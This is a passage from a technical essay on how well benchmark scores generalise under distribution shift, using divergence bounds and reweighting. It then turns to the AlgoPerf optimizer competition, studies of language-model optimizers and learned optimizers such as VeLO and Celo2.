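Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the score on the target distribution can be anything from 0.63 to 0.93. (The total variation bound gives a wider range, 0.60 to 1.00, because it doesn't use the system's score on the 70%.) Testing more benchmark tasks doesn't narrow this range. If the 0.90 comes from 200 random tasks, the range widens to between 0.56 and almost 1.

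The ranking of systems is also uncertain. A second system that scores 0.75 on the benchmark falls 0.105 behind the first in overall target score because of the familiar 70% of tasks. It still ranks higher overall if it scores more than 0.35 above the first on the unseen family.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how scores on untested tasks relate to scores on tested ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, assume that the gap between two models changes gradually as questions get harder. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much weight has to move along the scale and how far. If every target question were slightly harder than every benchmark question, the total variation distance would be 1 and the bound above would be useless, but the Wasserstein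 distance could be tiny. The gap between the models changes by at most L times this distance between the benchmark and the target, where L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.10, a model that leads by more than 10 percentage points on the target can't trail on the benchmark.

Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues analysed, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. They use an even spread as the default when nothing is known about the target, but real users may well need a different one. Difficulty is also only one property of a task, and they estimate it from the results of existing models. A particular model can still perform very differently on two families of tasks with the same average difficulty.

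### Reweighting the tasks that were tested

If P gives some weight to every task that occurs under Q, we can correct the average without new tests. We multiply each score by w(T) = q(T)/p(T), and the mean of w(T) · s(A, T) under P is exactly S(A; Q). Method A in the earlier table scores 90% on family X and 50% on family Y. If the benchmark is half X and half Y and the target is 80% X and 20% Y, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for X and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for Y. The corrected average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 82%, as in the table.

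The correction is less precise when the target contains many tasks that are rare in the test. Suppose only 10 of 200 tested tasks come from Y, but Y makes up half the target. Each Y task then has a weight of 10, while each X task has a weight of about 0.53. A common rule of thumb divides the number of tasks by the mean squared weight, which implies that the 200 tasks give only about as much precision as 38 sampled directly from the target. Reweighting by family also requires the tested tasks in each family to be typical of that family in the target.

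When the benchmark contains no tasks from a family in the target, p(T) is zero and the ratio is undefined. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes the same limit for medical prediction models, which researchers often test on patients from another dataset. They can reweight these patients to resemble a chosen population, but they can't account for kinds of patients missing from the dataset. The estimate also depends on how well they can measure similarity. In the worked case above, reweighting doesn't change the range of 0.63 to 0.93.

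### Moving a classifier to new data

For a single classifier, theory can replace some of the missing information with unlabelled data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that was trained on a source domain, such as the email of existing users, and then applied to a target domain, such as the email of a new user. For every h in a set H of classifiers,

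target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ.

The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves. If h has a source error of 5%, the middle term is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, then the target error is at most 19%. With finite samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

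Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound based on total variation, but they prefer the one based on classifiers. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that don't affect any classifier in H. A divergence based on classifiers is easier to estimate. Researchers label source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the best classifier does, the closer the domains are by this measure. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it.

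One can't estimate λ from unlabelled data. Suppose two users receive the same mix of email, a fifth of it newsletters, which one user considers spam and the other wants to read. The divergence is zero because the mix is the same, yet if the users agree about everything else, a perfect filter for the first has an error of 20% for the second. The bound holds here only because λ is also 20%. The covariate shift assumption excludes such cases by definition. Ben-David and colleagues require only that some classifier work well on both domains, but one can't check this without labels from the target.

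### Learners that meet shifted tasks

Two recent results address shifts in the distribution of tasks that a learning method meets. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents meta-trained on many environments. The drop in average total reward from the training tasks to the target tasks is at most

(√(2D) + two further terms) / (1 − γ),

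where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the target distribution, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. One of the further terms measures how much the learner's general settings depend on the particular training tasks, and it shrinks as their number grows. The other measures how much each adapted policy depends on its own task, and remains even with unlimited training tasks. √(2D) doesn't shrink either.

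Liu splits D into differences in starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in rewards. The bound counts a change in the starting state once, but a change in the responses or rewards at every step. The analysis assumes independent draws of training tasks, a finite number of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The bound can be very loose. If the target adds an unseen family of tasks with 30% of the weight, D is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, and the first term alone allows a drop of 84% of the maximum total reward, while a bound based on total variation allows 30%.

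D is also infinite when training includes tasks that never occur in the target. Liu therefore analyses separately the case where the target is a subset of the training tasks, and finds that adding many tasks with little relation to the target can make the upper bound worse, though this doesn't prove that the agent itself does worse.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, have a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem. Their Transformer trains on many regression tasks and then predicts a new function's values from n noisy examples in its input. They measure the shift by the chi-squared divergence χ², which equals the mean squared weight from the reweighting example minus 1. The prediction error, beyond that of someone who knows the true function, is at most

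4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2B.

R bounds the size of the function's values. E measures how far the Transformer is from the ideal predictor for its training distribution, and B is the error of that ideal predictor on the target tasks. Only the first term contains the size of the shift. A large enough Transformer with enough training data can make E as small as we like.

For functions with smoothness β and d inputs, the total error is then at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of examples. This bound holds for every target distribution within a fixed chi-squared distance of the training distribution. Even a method that knew the target distribution in advance couldn't improve on this rate for targets that weight no task too heavily relative to training. With β = 2 and one input, ten times as many examples reduce the bound by a factor of about 6.

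A larger ball requires a larger model and more training data. If the target covers only 1% of the training distribution, χ² + 1 = 100, and E must be 100 times smaller to keep the first term the same. Ma and colleagues therefore expect that further training on the target tasks may still help a model of fixed size when the shift is large. Their theorem also requires every target task to lie within the range of the training tasks, because χ² is otherwise infinite.

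The three measures of shift give quite different results for the same changes:

| Change from training to target | Total variation | D, as in Liu | χ², as in Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X rises from 50% to 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Unseen family makes up 30% of the target | 0.30 | 0.36 | infinite |
| Target is 1% of the training distribution | 0.99 | infinite | 99 |

In Ma and colleagues' analysis, training a model on a very broad range of tasks and then using it on a few of them does no harm, provided that the model is large enough and has trained on enough tasks. If a family of tasks is missing from training, their bound is infinite, however large the model is.

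## Training algorithms that set their own hyperparameters

S(A; P) has a value only if someone can run A, and most optimizers can't be run as they stand. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, is a rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of examples. Before using it, someone has to choose a learning rate, a schedule for lowering it, a weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and several other values. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* therefore calls such an optimizer a template. We can compare it with other methods once someone fixes these values or a procedure for finding them.

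### Why the settings belong to the method

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* tested 100 settings of each of four optimizers on AlgoPerf's original eight workloads. For each optimizer, it identified the setting with the smallest worst-case shortfall, measured against the best setting for each workload. That shortfall was 16.9% for NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, and between 19.5% and 23.9% for the other three optimizers.

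The result also depends on the range of settings searched. The same researchers simulated 20 trials of AdamW with settings from a narrow range, and 20 with settings from a broad range that contained the narrow one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a vision transformer reached a median error of 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. AlgoPerf's target for this workload is 22.7%, so the median met the target only with the narrow range. The broad range can't do worse if there are enough trials, but few people can run that many.

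Small changes to a workload can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, Nesterov momentum, an older optimizer, had a test error of 3.8%, and AdamW had 4.1%. When the researchers changed how far the filters move at each step in the last block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. Which optimizer is better on the modified network therefore depends on whether a warm-up counts as part of the method.

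*Breaking Precision Walls in First-, Second-, and Zeroth-Order Optimizers* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Choi and colleagues reversed or erased differences between optimizers just by tuning more of their hyperparameters. Schmidt and colleagues later treated Adam with only its learning rate tuned and Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned as two different optimizers. That seems the right convention, since the two can have different scores on every task.

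### How AlgoPerf turns training times into a score

The first AlgoPerf competition had eight base workloads, the current nine without language modelling. Entries compete on how fast they reach a target score on fixed hardware. The *AlgoPerf* page of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, lists time budgets from about two hours for click prediction to 21.5 hours for the vision transformer. Entrants may choose a batch size for each workload, but every other setting has to come from a rule that is the same for all workloads.

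Under external tuning, entrants supply a range of hyperparameters or a list of five settings. The organisers run five trials on each workload and count only the fastest. They had planned 20 trials but cut the number to save computing time and to make it harder for entries to overfit the chosen workloads. Under self-tuning, the organisers do one run with three times the time budget. They repeat the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and take the median.

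"Self-tuning" is a loose term, because an entry may use the same fixed hyperparameters on every workload, as the winner did. Its developers chose those values in advance, knowing the eight base workloads.

The organisers also tested entries on six held-out workloads, which were base workloads with slight changes, such as a different activation function. They drew these variants only after the entries were final. An entry that failed on a variant lost its result on the corresponding base workload.

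AlgoPerf combines the times using performance profiles. Let r be an entry's time on a workload divided by the fastest entry's time. An entry's performance profile at τ is the share of workloads on which it reaches the target with r ≤ τ. At τ = 1 this is the share on which it is the fastest, and the curve rises as τ increases. The benchmark score is the area under the curve from τ = 1 to τ = 4, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1.

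Each workload adds a strip from r to 4 to that area. The score is therefore the mean over workloads of

(4 − r) / 3,

with zero for any workload on which the entry misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. This has the form S(A; P) with equal weights, except that the score on each task also depends on who else entered. Here is an example with three workloads and times in hours:

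| Entry | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | Workload 3 | Score if only A and B enter | Score if C enters too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| B | 30 | 16 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | missed | missed | – | 0.33 |

Without C, A's times are 1, 1.25 and 1.2 times the fastest, which give scores of 1, 0.92 and 0.93 and a mean of 0.95. B scores much lower on workload 1, where it takes three times as long as A. When C is added, it reaches only the workload 1 target, but it does so in two hours, and both A and B take more than four times as long. This removes A's large advantage on that workload, and B moves ahead overall although neither A nor B has changed.

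### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of about 4,000 training runs. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning ruleset with a score of 0.8542, compared with 0.8194 for the baseline, NAdamW with one fixed setting. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a running average of the weights instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so the length of training doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

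The other entries did far worse. An entry that ran NAdamW with three settings one after another scored 0.3308, because the time spent on all three counted. Two versions of an optimizer meta-trained on small tasks scored 0.1420 and 0.0903, and the last entry scored zero.

The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 8% faster on average than the baseline, which came second. Both reached the same seven targets. Schedule-Free AdamW was clearly faster on MRI reconstruction, the vision transformer and molecular property prediction, and about as fast as the baseline on click prediction. The baseline was faster on translation and both speech workloads, so someone who trains only speech and translation systems should have preferred it.

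Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning with a score of 0.7784, and another version of Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.7077. Shampoo was about 28% faster than the external baseline on average, but it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight base workloads. Five different entries were fastest on at least one workload. No entry in either ruleset reached every target. Only one reached the target for training ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, and that entry missed the target on a speech workload.

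Kasimbeg and colleagues also calculated average speed-ups over the baseline, which rank the entries differently. The entry CASPR Adaptive had valid results on only four of the eight workloads and came eighth on the benchmark score, yet it was third on average speed-up. The average assumes that an entry which missed a target would have reached it just after time ran out, so an entry that would never have reached the target was penalized no more than one that just missed it. The benchmark score gives zero in both cases, which is a severe penalty for a near miss. Neither measure is wrong, but the benchmark score is more useful to someone who needs a model that works at all.

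### What happens when the workloads change

When Kasimbeg and colleagues dropped one workload at a time, the rankings stayed largely the same. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning ruleset every time, and Shampoo won the external tuning ruleset in seven cases out of eight. Without the molecular workload, Schedule-Free AdamW beat Shampoo on the external ruleset, 0.81 to 0.77.

This exception resembles the example with entry C. CASPR Adaptive was more than four times as fast as Schedule-Free AdamW on the variant of the molecular workload. Schedule-Free AdamW therefore received no credit for the base workload, although it had reached the target in less than a third of the time budget.

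The stability of the other rankings is weak evidence of robustness, because dropping one of eight equally weighted workloads moves only an eighth of the weight. By the total variation bound, no score can then change by more than 0.125 (Shampoo's rose by 0.11 without ResNet-50). The external ruleset's rankings changed more on the benchmark's proposed qualification set, which was designed to take less compute. That set has three workloads (click prediction, translation and molecular property prediction) and no variants. On it, Schedule-Free AdamW came first, CASPR Adaptive rose from eighth to fifth, and Amos fell from seventh to tenth. The order in the self-tuning ruleset didn't change, but the gaps between most of its entries were wide.

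Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend removing the held-out variants. The variants need a lot of computing time and engineering work, and nobody can prepare them until the entries are final. Ignoring them changes the external ranking only by swapping CASPR Adaptive and Amos. They think one or two new base workloads, such as language modelling, would give similar benefits for less effort.

The ranking understates the effect of the variants, however. Without them, the gap between the scores of Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW shrinks from 0.071 to 0.004. The variants also explain why the self-tuning winner would have ranked low in the external ruleset. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated that it would have scored 0.4804 and come eighth, behind a baseline with 0.5707. Yet it was about 10% faster than that baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though it had one trial and the baseline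 had five. The published times imply that its results on click prediction and the molecular workload would not have counted because it was too slow on their variants. With the variants ignored, it would have scored roughly 0.65 and the baseline 0.59.

It had reached the targets on both variants well within the time budget, so the penalty came from the four-times rule and not from a failure to train. That is a better reason to change the rule than to give up hidden workloads, which were the only part of the test that developers couldn't tune for. Kasimbeg and colleagues admit that the variants may have discouraged overfitting, an effect that nobody can see in the results. A new base workload has the advantage that it can add a whole task family, whereas the variants only alter familiar ones.

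### The 2026 results

In the 2026 round, adding a language-modelling workload revealed a failure by the winning entry. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads, including the new one. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.5679, but it reached only six of the nine targets. It missed the language-modelling target, which 11 of the 13 entries reached. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target. A second implementation of the same algorithm, written in the JAX framework instead of PyTorch, reached the language-modelling target but missed translation and both speech targets, and came fifth. The researchers attribute the different results to the frameworks' running speeds.

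Two other entries were versions of AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. One came second and the other twelfth. The second-place entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads run for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average never had much influence and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. The twelfth-place entry, which used the slow average, scored just 0.2464 overall but tied for the fastest time on language modelling.

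The target score is also part of a workload. When the researchers made every target 10% easier, the genuine AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second, the original winner fell to third, and the original winner's JAX version took first. The change eased some workloads much more than others. NAdamW reached the easier target for click prediction in about 5% of the original time, compared with 75% for language modelling.

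A separate study ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. The score is the time budget divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over workloads, so higher is faster. For runs that hadn't reached the target, the study extrapolated the training curve up to twice the budget.

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload | Settings with an average of 0.2 or less |
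|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is the best of the four for someone who can search thoroughly on each workload, and NAdamW is the best for someone who needs one setting for all workloads. With five or fewer random trials, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because almost none of its settings fail. This is partly because its search range was narrow. The learning rates tried for DiLoCo varied by a factor of about three, compared with 500 for NAdamW, so whoever chose DiLoCo's range had already done much of the tuning.

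Giving every optimizer the same number of trials is therefore only part of a fair comparison. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies models that generate data by removing noise, gives each optimizer 100 trials on two datasets and 50 on two others. With a few exceptions, the optimizers share a grid for the learning rate and weight decay, and the researchers report the whole search budget along with the winning settings. But an optimizer with more hyperparameters has more combinations to cover in the same number of trials. AdEMAMix had seven hyperparameters in the AlgoPerf study, which helps explain why so many of its settings failed.

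### Optimizers for language models

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) covers language-model training, a narrower target than AlgoPerf's nine workloads. It compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had claimed that a new optimizer was up to twice as fast as AdamW. The study found that tuning a single hyperparameter, the learning rate, in a widely used AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a small model, so much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines.

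The researchers tuned every optimizer in the same way. They started from settings like those in the paper that introduced it, varied one hyperparameter at a time, and kept any clear improvement until no change helped. They repeated this search for several combinations of model size and amount of data. Searching for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best settings at smaller sizes and extrapolated. A full search for AdamW at the largest size confirmed that the formula worked well for that optimizer.

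The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based. AdamW scales the update of each weight separately, while Muon, SOAP and Kron multiply the gradient of a whole weight matrix by other matrices. Wen and colleagues measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. For matrix-based optimizers, the speed-up fell from about 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the gain no longer appeared in ordinary benchmarks, where Muon averaged 66.98% across ten tests and AdamW averaged 67.15%.

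*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), a parallel study, trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters and reached a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly ahead at the largest size, though neither is matrix-based in Wen and colleagues' sense. SOAP did better than AdamW on shorter runs but worse on longer ones, whereas in Wen and colleagues' study SOAP's advantage grew with the amount of data. Schedule-Free AdamW, which won both AlgoPerf rounds under self-tuning, scaled poorly.

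Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 0.02 and 0.1 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which favours optimizers that average over many steps. Batch size doesn't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. For those results, Wen and colleagues point to tuning, because Semenov and colleagues used lower learning rates, partly carried over from smaller models, and didn't tune Muon's two learning rates in the same way.

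Even with better tuning, the ranking of optimizers would still depend on batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model where each family of optimizers has its best hyperparameters for every batch size. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer but less noisy updates, and different optimizers suit different points on that trade-off. Either the task description or the tuning rule therefore has to include batch size.

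The decline from 1.4 to 1.1 is also in dispute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a 190-million-parameter model. For wider models, they used theory to adjust the learning rate and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, the three matrix-based optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly vanished. Dividing both by the width, which works well for AdamW, still left Muon with less than a 1.1-fold advantage on the largest model.

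Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings for larger models explain the earlier decline, but they haven't shown this for Wen and colleagues' runs, which used a fitted formula and much larger batches. Even small errors in the settings could explain it. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in a language model's loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed to reach it, which is as large as the whole advantage.

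## Optimizers and reinforcement-learning rules that were themselves learned

Another way to avoid tuning an optimizer is to train it. A learned optimizer replaces AdamW's fixed formula with a small neural network that receives gradients and other measurements and outputs a change to each weight. Its developers train this network on many tasks, hoping that users can apply it to new ones without tuning it. Its inductive bias therefore depends on both the network's design and the tasks the developers chose.

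### Two nested loops

The inner loop is an ordinary training run. At step t,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − U(g(t), s(t); φ),

where θ stands for the weights of the network in training and g for the gradient. The state s holds other information, such as running averages of past gradients. U is the learned optimizer, and φ stands for its own weights, which stay constant during the run.

The outer loop changes φ to reduce

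J(φ; P) = the mean of L(φ, T) for tasks T drawn from P,

where L(φ, T) is the loss when U trains a network on task T, either averaged over the run or taken at the end. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, define a task here as a dataset, a loss function and the initial weights of a particular network. J has the same form as S(A; P), with a loss instead of a score, but here P is the distribution of meta-training tasks.

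P matters even if the optimizer learns only one number, the learning rate α. Suppose each task has a single weight θ, which starts at 1, and a loss of hθ²/2, where h is the steepness. One step of gradient descent multiplies the loss by (1 − αh)². If every meta-training task has h = 1, the outer loop finds α = 1, which solves such tasks in one step. On a task with h = 4, the same α multiplies the loss by 9.

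When tasks with h = 1 and h = 4 are equally common, the best step size α for a single step is about 0.26. That step cuts the loss to 55% of its starting value on the shallow tasks (h = 1) and to 0.2% on the steep ones (h = 4), which count for more in the average because their starting losses are larger. On a new task with h = 10, the same α multiplies the loss by 2.6 at every step, so training diverges.

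A real learned optimizer has thousands of weights or more, and calculating exact gradients for them through a long training run is often unstable. Researchers therefore tend to use evolution strategies. They add a small random change ε to φ, subtract the same change, run the inner loop both ways, and compare the losses. Averaging

ε · [L(φ + ε, T) − L(φ − ε, T)] / 2σ²

over many random changes gives an estimate of the gradient, where σ² is the variance of ε. Each update of φ thus requires many runs or partial runs of the inner loop. This is why developers use small networks and short runs for meta-training, although users mostly want to save time on large networks and long runs.

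### VeLO and its own tests

The largest project of this kind is Google's VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Its meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). For each weight matrix or other block of weights, a recurrent network with 512 units receives summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer, which calculates the update for each weight in the block. Because the same calculation applies to every weight, VeLO can train networks of any size.

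The developers generated meta-training tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets, losses and sizes. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. Running times varied by a factor of more than 1,000, so the developers sampled fast tasks more often to save compute. They also scaled the gradient from each task to the same length before averaging, so that tasks with large losses didn't dominate the way they do in the steepness example. Both choices change the effective weights in P.

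Metz and colleagues' main test, VeLOdrome, has 83 tasks, each small enough to train in under an hour on one chip. For each task, they asked how many steps Adam with a tuned learning rate would need to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW.

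These results mostly concern tasks close to the meta-training distribution. Metz and colleagues describe the VeLOdrome tasks as similar to those used for meta-training but less unusual. They also tried VeLO on types of model absent from meta-training, and it often did well. For example, when training an object detector, it reached a lower training loss than the usual optimizer. When training a 200-million-parameter model that plays Atari games by predicting sequences, it reached about the same loss as tuned Adam.

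Scale was a bigger problem. VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and only a few of its meta-training tasks were even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than untuned Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. A language model with 100 million parameters also diverged on many runs until the researchers added weight decay, which gave VeLO a hyperparameter to tune.

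Run length had a similar effect. Meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, followed by a shorter phase with runs of up to 200,000. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000. With 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than it had in shorter runs. It also did badly when it took over a partly trained network, because every meta-training run had started from random weights.

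### The independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four AlgoPerf workloads: click prediction, MRI reconstruction, ResNet-50 on ImageNet and molecular property prediction. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. They measured speed with AlgoPerf's score, which is 1 for an optimizer that is fastest on every workload, and set separate targets for training and validation data. Validation data is held out of training, so it shows how well the network does on new examples.

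| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to finish in 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Two momentum methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

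Adam reached all four training targets first, although VeLO's developers had trained it specifically to lower training loss. However, VeLO had the best validation score when the optimizers were compared by time. The title and abstract contain little indication of this result, which matters more to most users because they want models that work on new data.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of the workloads are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that minimises training loss less well can reach a better validation score. VeLO also takes longer per step, so it completes fewer steps in a fixed time, which has the same effect as stopping early. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest validation loss on ImageNet, 1.50 against 1.63 for the next best. On the molecular workload, it had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers but the highest validation loss.

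VeLO needs to know the total number of steps in advance, and Rezk and colleagues consider this a hyperparameter that the original claims left out. When they gave VeLO the number of steps that fit in the full time budget, it reached the training target for the molecular workload but not for click prediction. With 75% of that number, it reached the target for click prediction but not for the molecular workload. However, any optimizer with a learning-rate schedule also needs a planned length. According to the appendix of *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, the baselines' schedules were set to end after 75% of the steps that AlgoPerf suggests. The 75% setting is therefore the fairer comparison for VeLO, though its training score is no better.

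The baselines used default settings, and tuning could only have helped them. This makes VeLO's poor training scores more convincing and its good validation scores less impressive. The test also covered only four workloads. Even if they had been drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality would put the mean score only within about 0.68 of the true value. The test is good evidence that VeLO isn't uniformly faster than hand-designed optimizers, but it can't show how often VeLO is the better choice.

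### Wider networks and artificial variety

To address VeLO's failures without spending even more compute on larger meta-training tasks, Thérien and colleagues changed the optimizer so that width, the number of units in each layer, matters less. A hidden unit adds up contributions from all m units in the layer below. If an optimizer changes each incoming weight by the same amount in a direction that matches the inputs, the unit's total changes in proportion to m. A step that suits a width of 128 therefore has eight times the effect at a width of 1,024. Dividing the updates in hidden layers by m, and adjusting the initial weights and the output layer to match, removes this effect. Researchers had already used this method, called µP, to transfer Adam's settings from small networks to large ones.

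Thérien and colleagues meta-trained their optimizers only on plain fully connected networks for image classification, with runs of 1,000 steps, then tested them on 35 tasks, including vision transformers and language models. For the same meta-training compute, optimizers with µP worked far better than those without it on networks wider than any in meta-training. The versions without µP had also been meta-trained on three different widths, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. The optimizers with µP also did surprisingly well on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training, which the theory behind µP doesn't explain.

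Varying the meta-training tasks still helped once the optimizer used µP. An optimizer meta-trained with µP on networks of three widths did better on wide networks than one meta-trained with µP on a single width. It was also ahead after 5,000 training steps, even though both had been meta-trained only on 1,000-step runs.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, kept the meta-training tasks constant and changed nearly everything else. Their optimizer, Celo, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train on only four datasets of images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The network being trained had one hidden layer with 32 units.

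They used task augmentation to make these tasks more varied. At the start of an inner run, they drew a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000, divided the initial weights by τ, and multiplied the weights by τ whenever the network used them. This left the network's initial function unchanged, but a step of a given size now changed the function τ times as much. One dataset therefore supplied tasks with very different sensitivities, similar to the different values of h in the example above.

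They also split the optimizer into a rule that sets the update's direction and a scheduler that sets its size, and trained the scheduler only after fixing the rule. On 17 tasks from VeLOdrome, they scored the learned optimizer by dividing the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by the learned optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 means the learned optimizer did better.

| Version of Celo | Score relative to tuned Adam |
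|---|---|
| Complete | 1.20 |
| Without task augmentation | 1.07 |
| Without the learned scheduler | 0.99 |
| Rule and scheduler trained together | 0.89 |

All four versions used the same four datasets, so the datasets can't explain the differences. These scores leave out the best and worst quarters of runs, which could hide an optimizer's failure on a fifth of its tasks, so Moudgil and colleagues also report the average shortfall below tuned Adam over all runs. It was 0.01 for the complete version and 0.16 when they trained the two parts together.

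### Celo2 leaves the step size to the user

Celo's scheduler did not generalize to large tasks, and its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), omits it. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2's update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four image datasets, with runs of at most 2,000 steps. VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours, which is hundreds of thousands of times as much even if GPU-hours and TPU-hours are only roughly comparable.

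For each block of weights, Celo2's small network outputs a list of changes d. Before applying them, the optimizer divides by their root mean square:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · d / rms(d).

If the network outputs 0.003 and −0.004 for two weights, the root mean square is about 0.0035 and the normalized changes are 0.85 and −1.13. If both outputs were 100 times larger, the normalized changes would be the same. The learned rule therefore determines only the relative sizes and signs of the changes, and the step size η sets how far the weights move. The full version also orthogonalizes the update of each matrix, as Muon does, so that all directions in the update have roughly equal strength.

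A rule that has learned both a direction and a step size from small tasks will take steps of the wrong size on a task with a very different steepness, even if the direction is good. With Celo2, the user can correct the step size but has to search for the best value, which varies a lot. In Moudgil and colleagues' tests, it was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters, 0.0002 for one with 124 million and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion.

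Celo2 stayed stable on the largest of these models, which is about a million times larger than the tasks in its meta-training, and it reached a lower loss than both AdamW and VeLO. It also reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. But on the language models, the researchers tried seven step sizes and three values of weight decay for Celo2, while VeLO ran in its default mode with no search. The comparison with AdamW is fairer because AdamW had at least as large a search as Celo2.

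In AlgoPerf's terms, VeLO is close to a self-tuning method, while Celo2 is externally tuned. Compared with VeLO, Celo2 relies less on meta-training and more on the user's hyperparameter search to adapt to each task.

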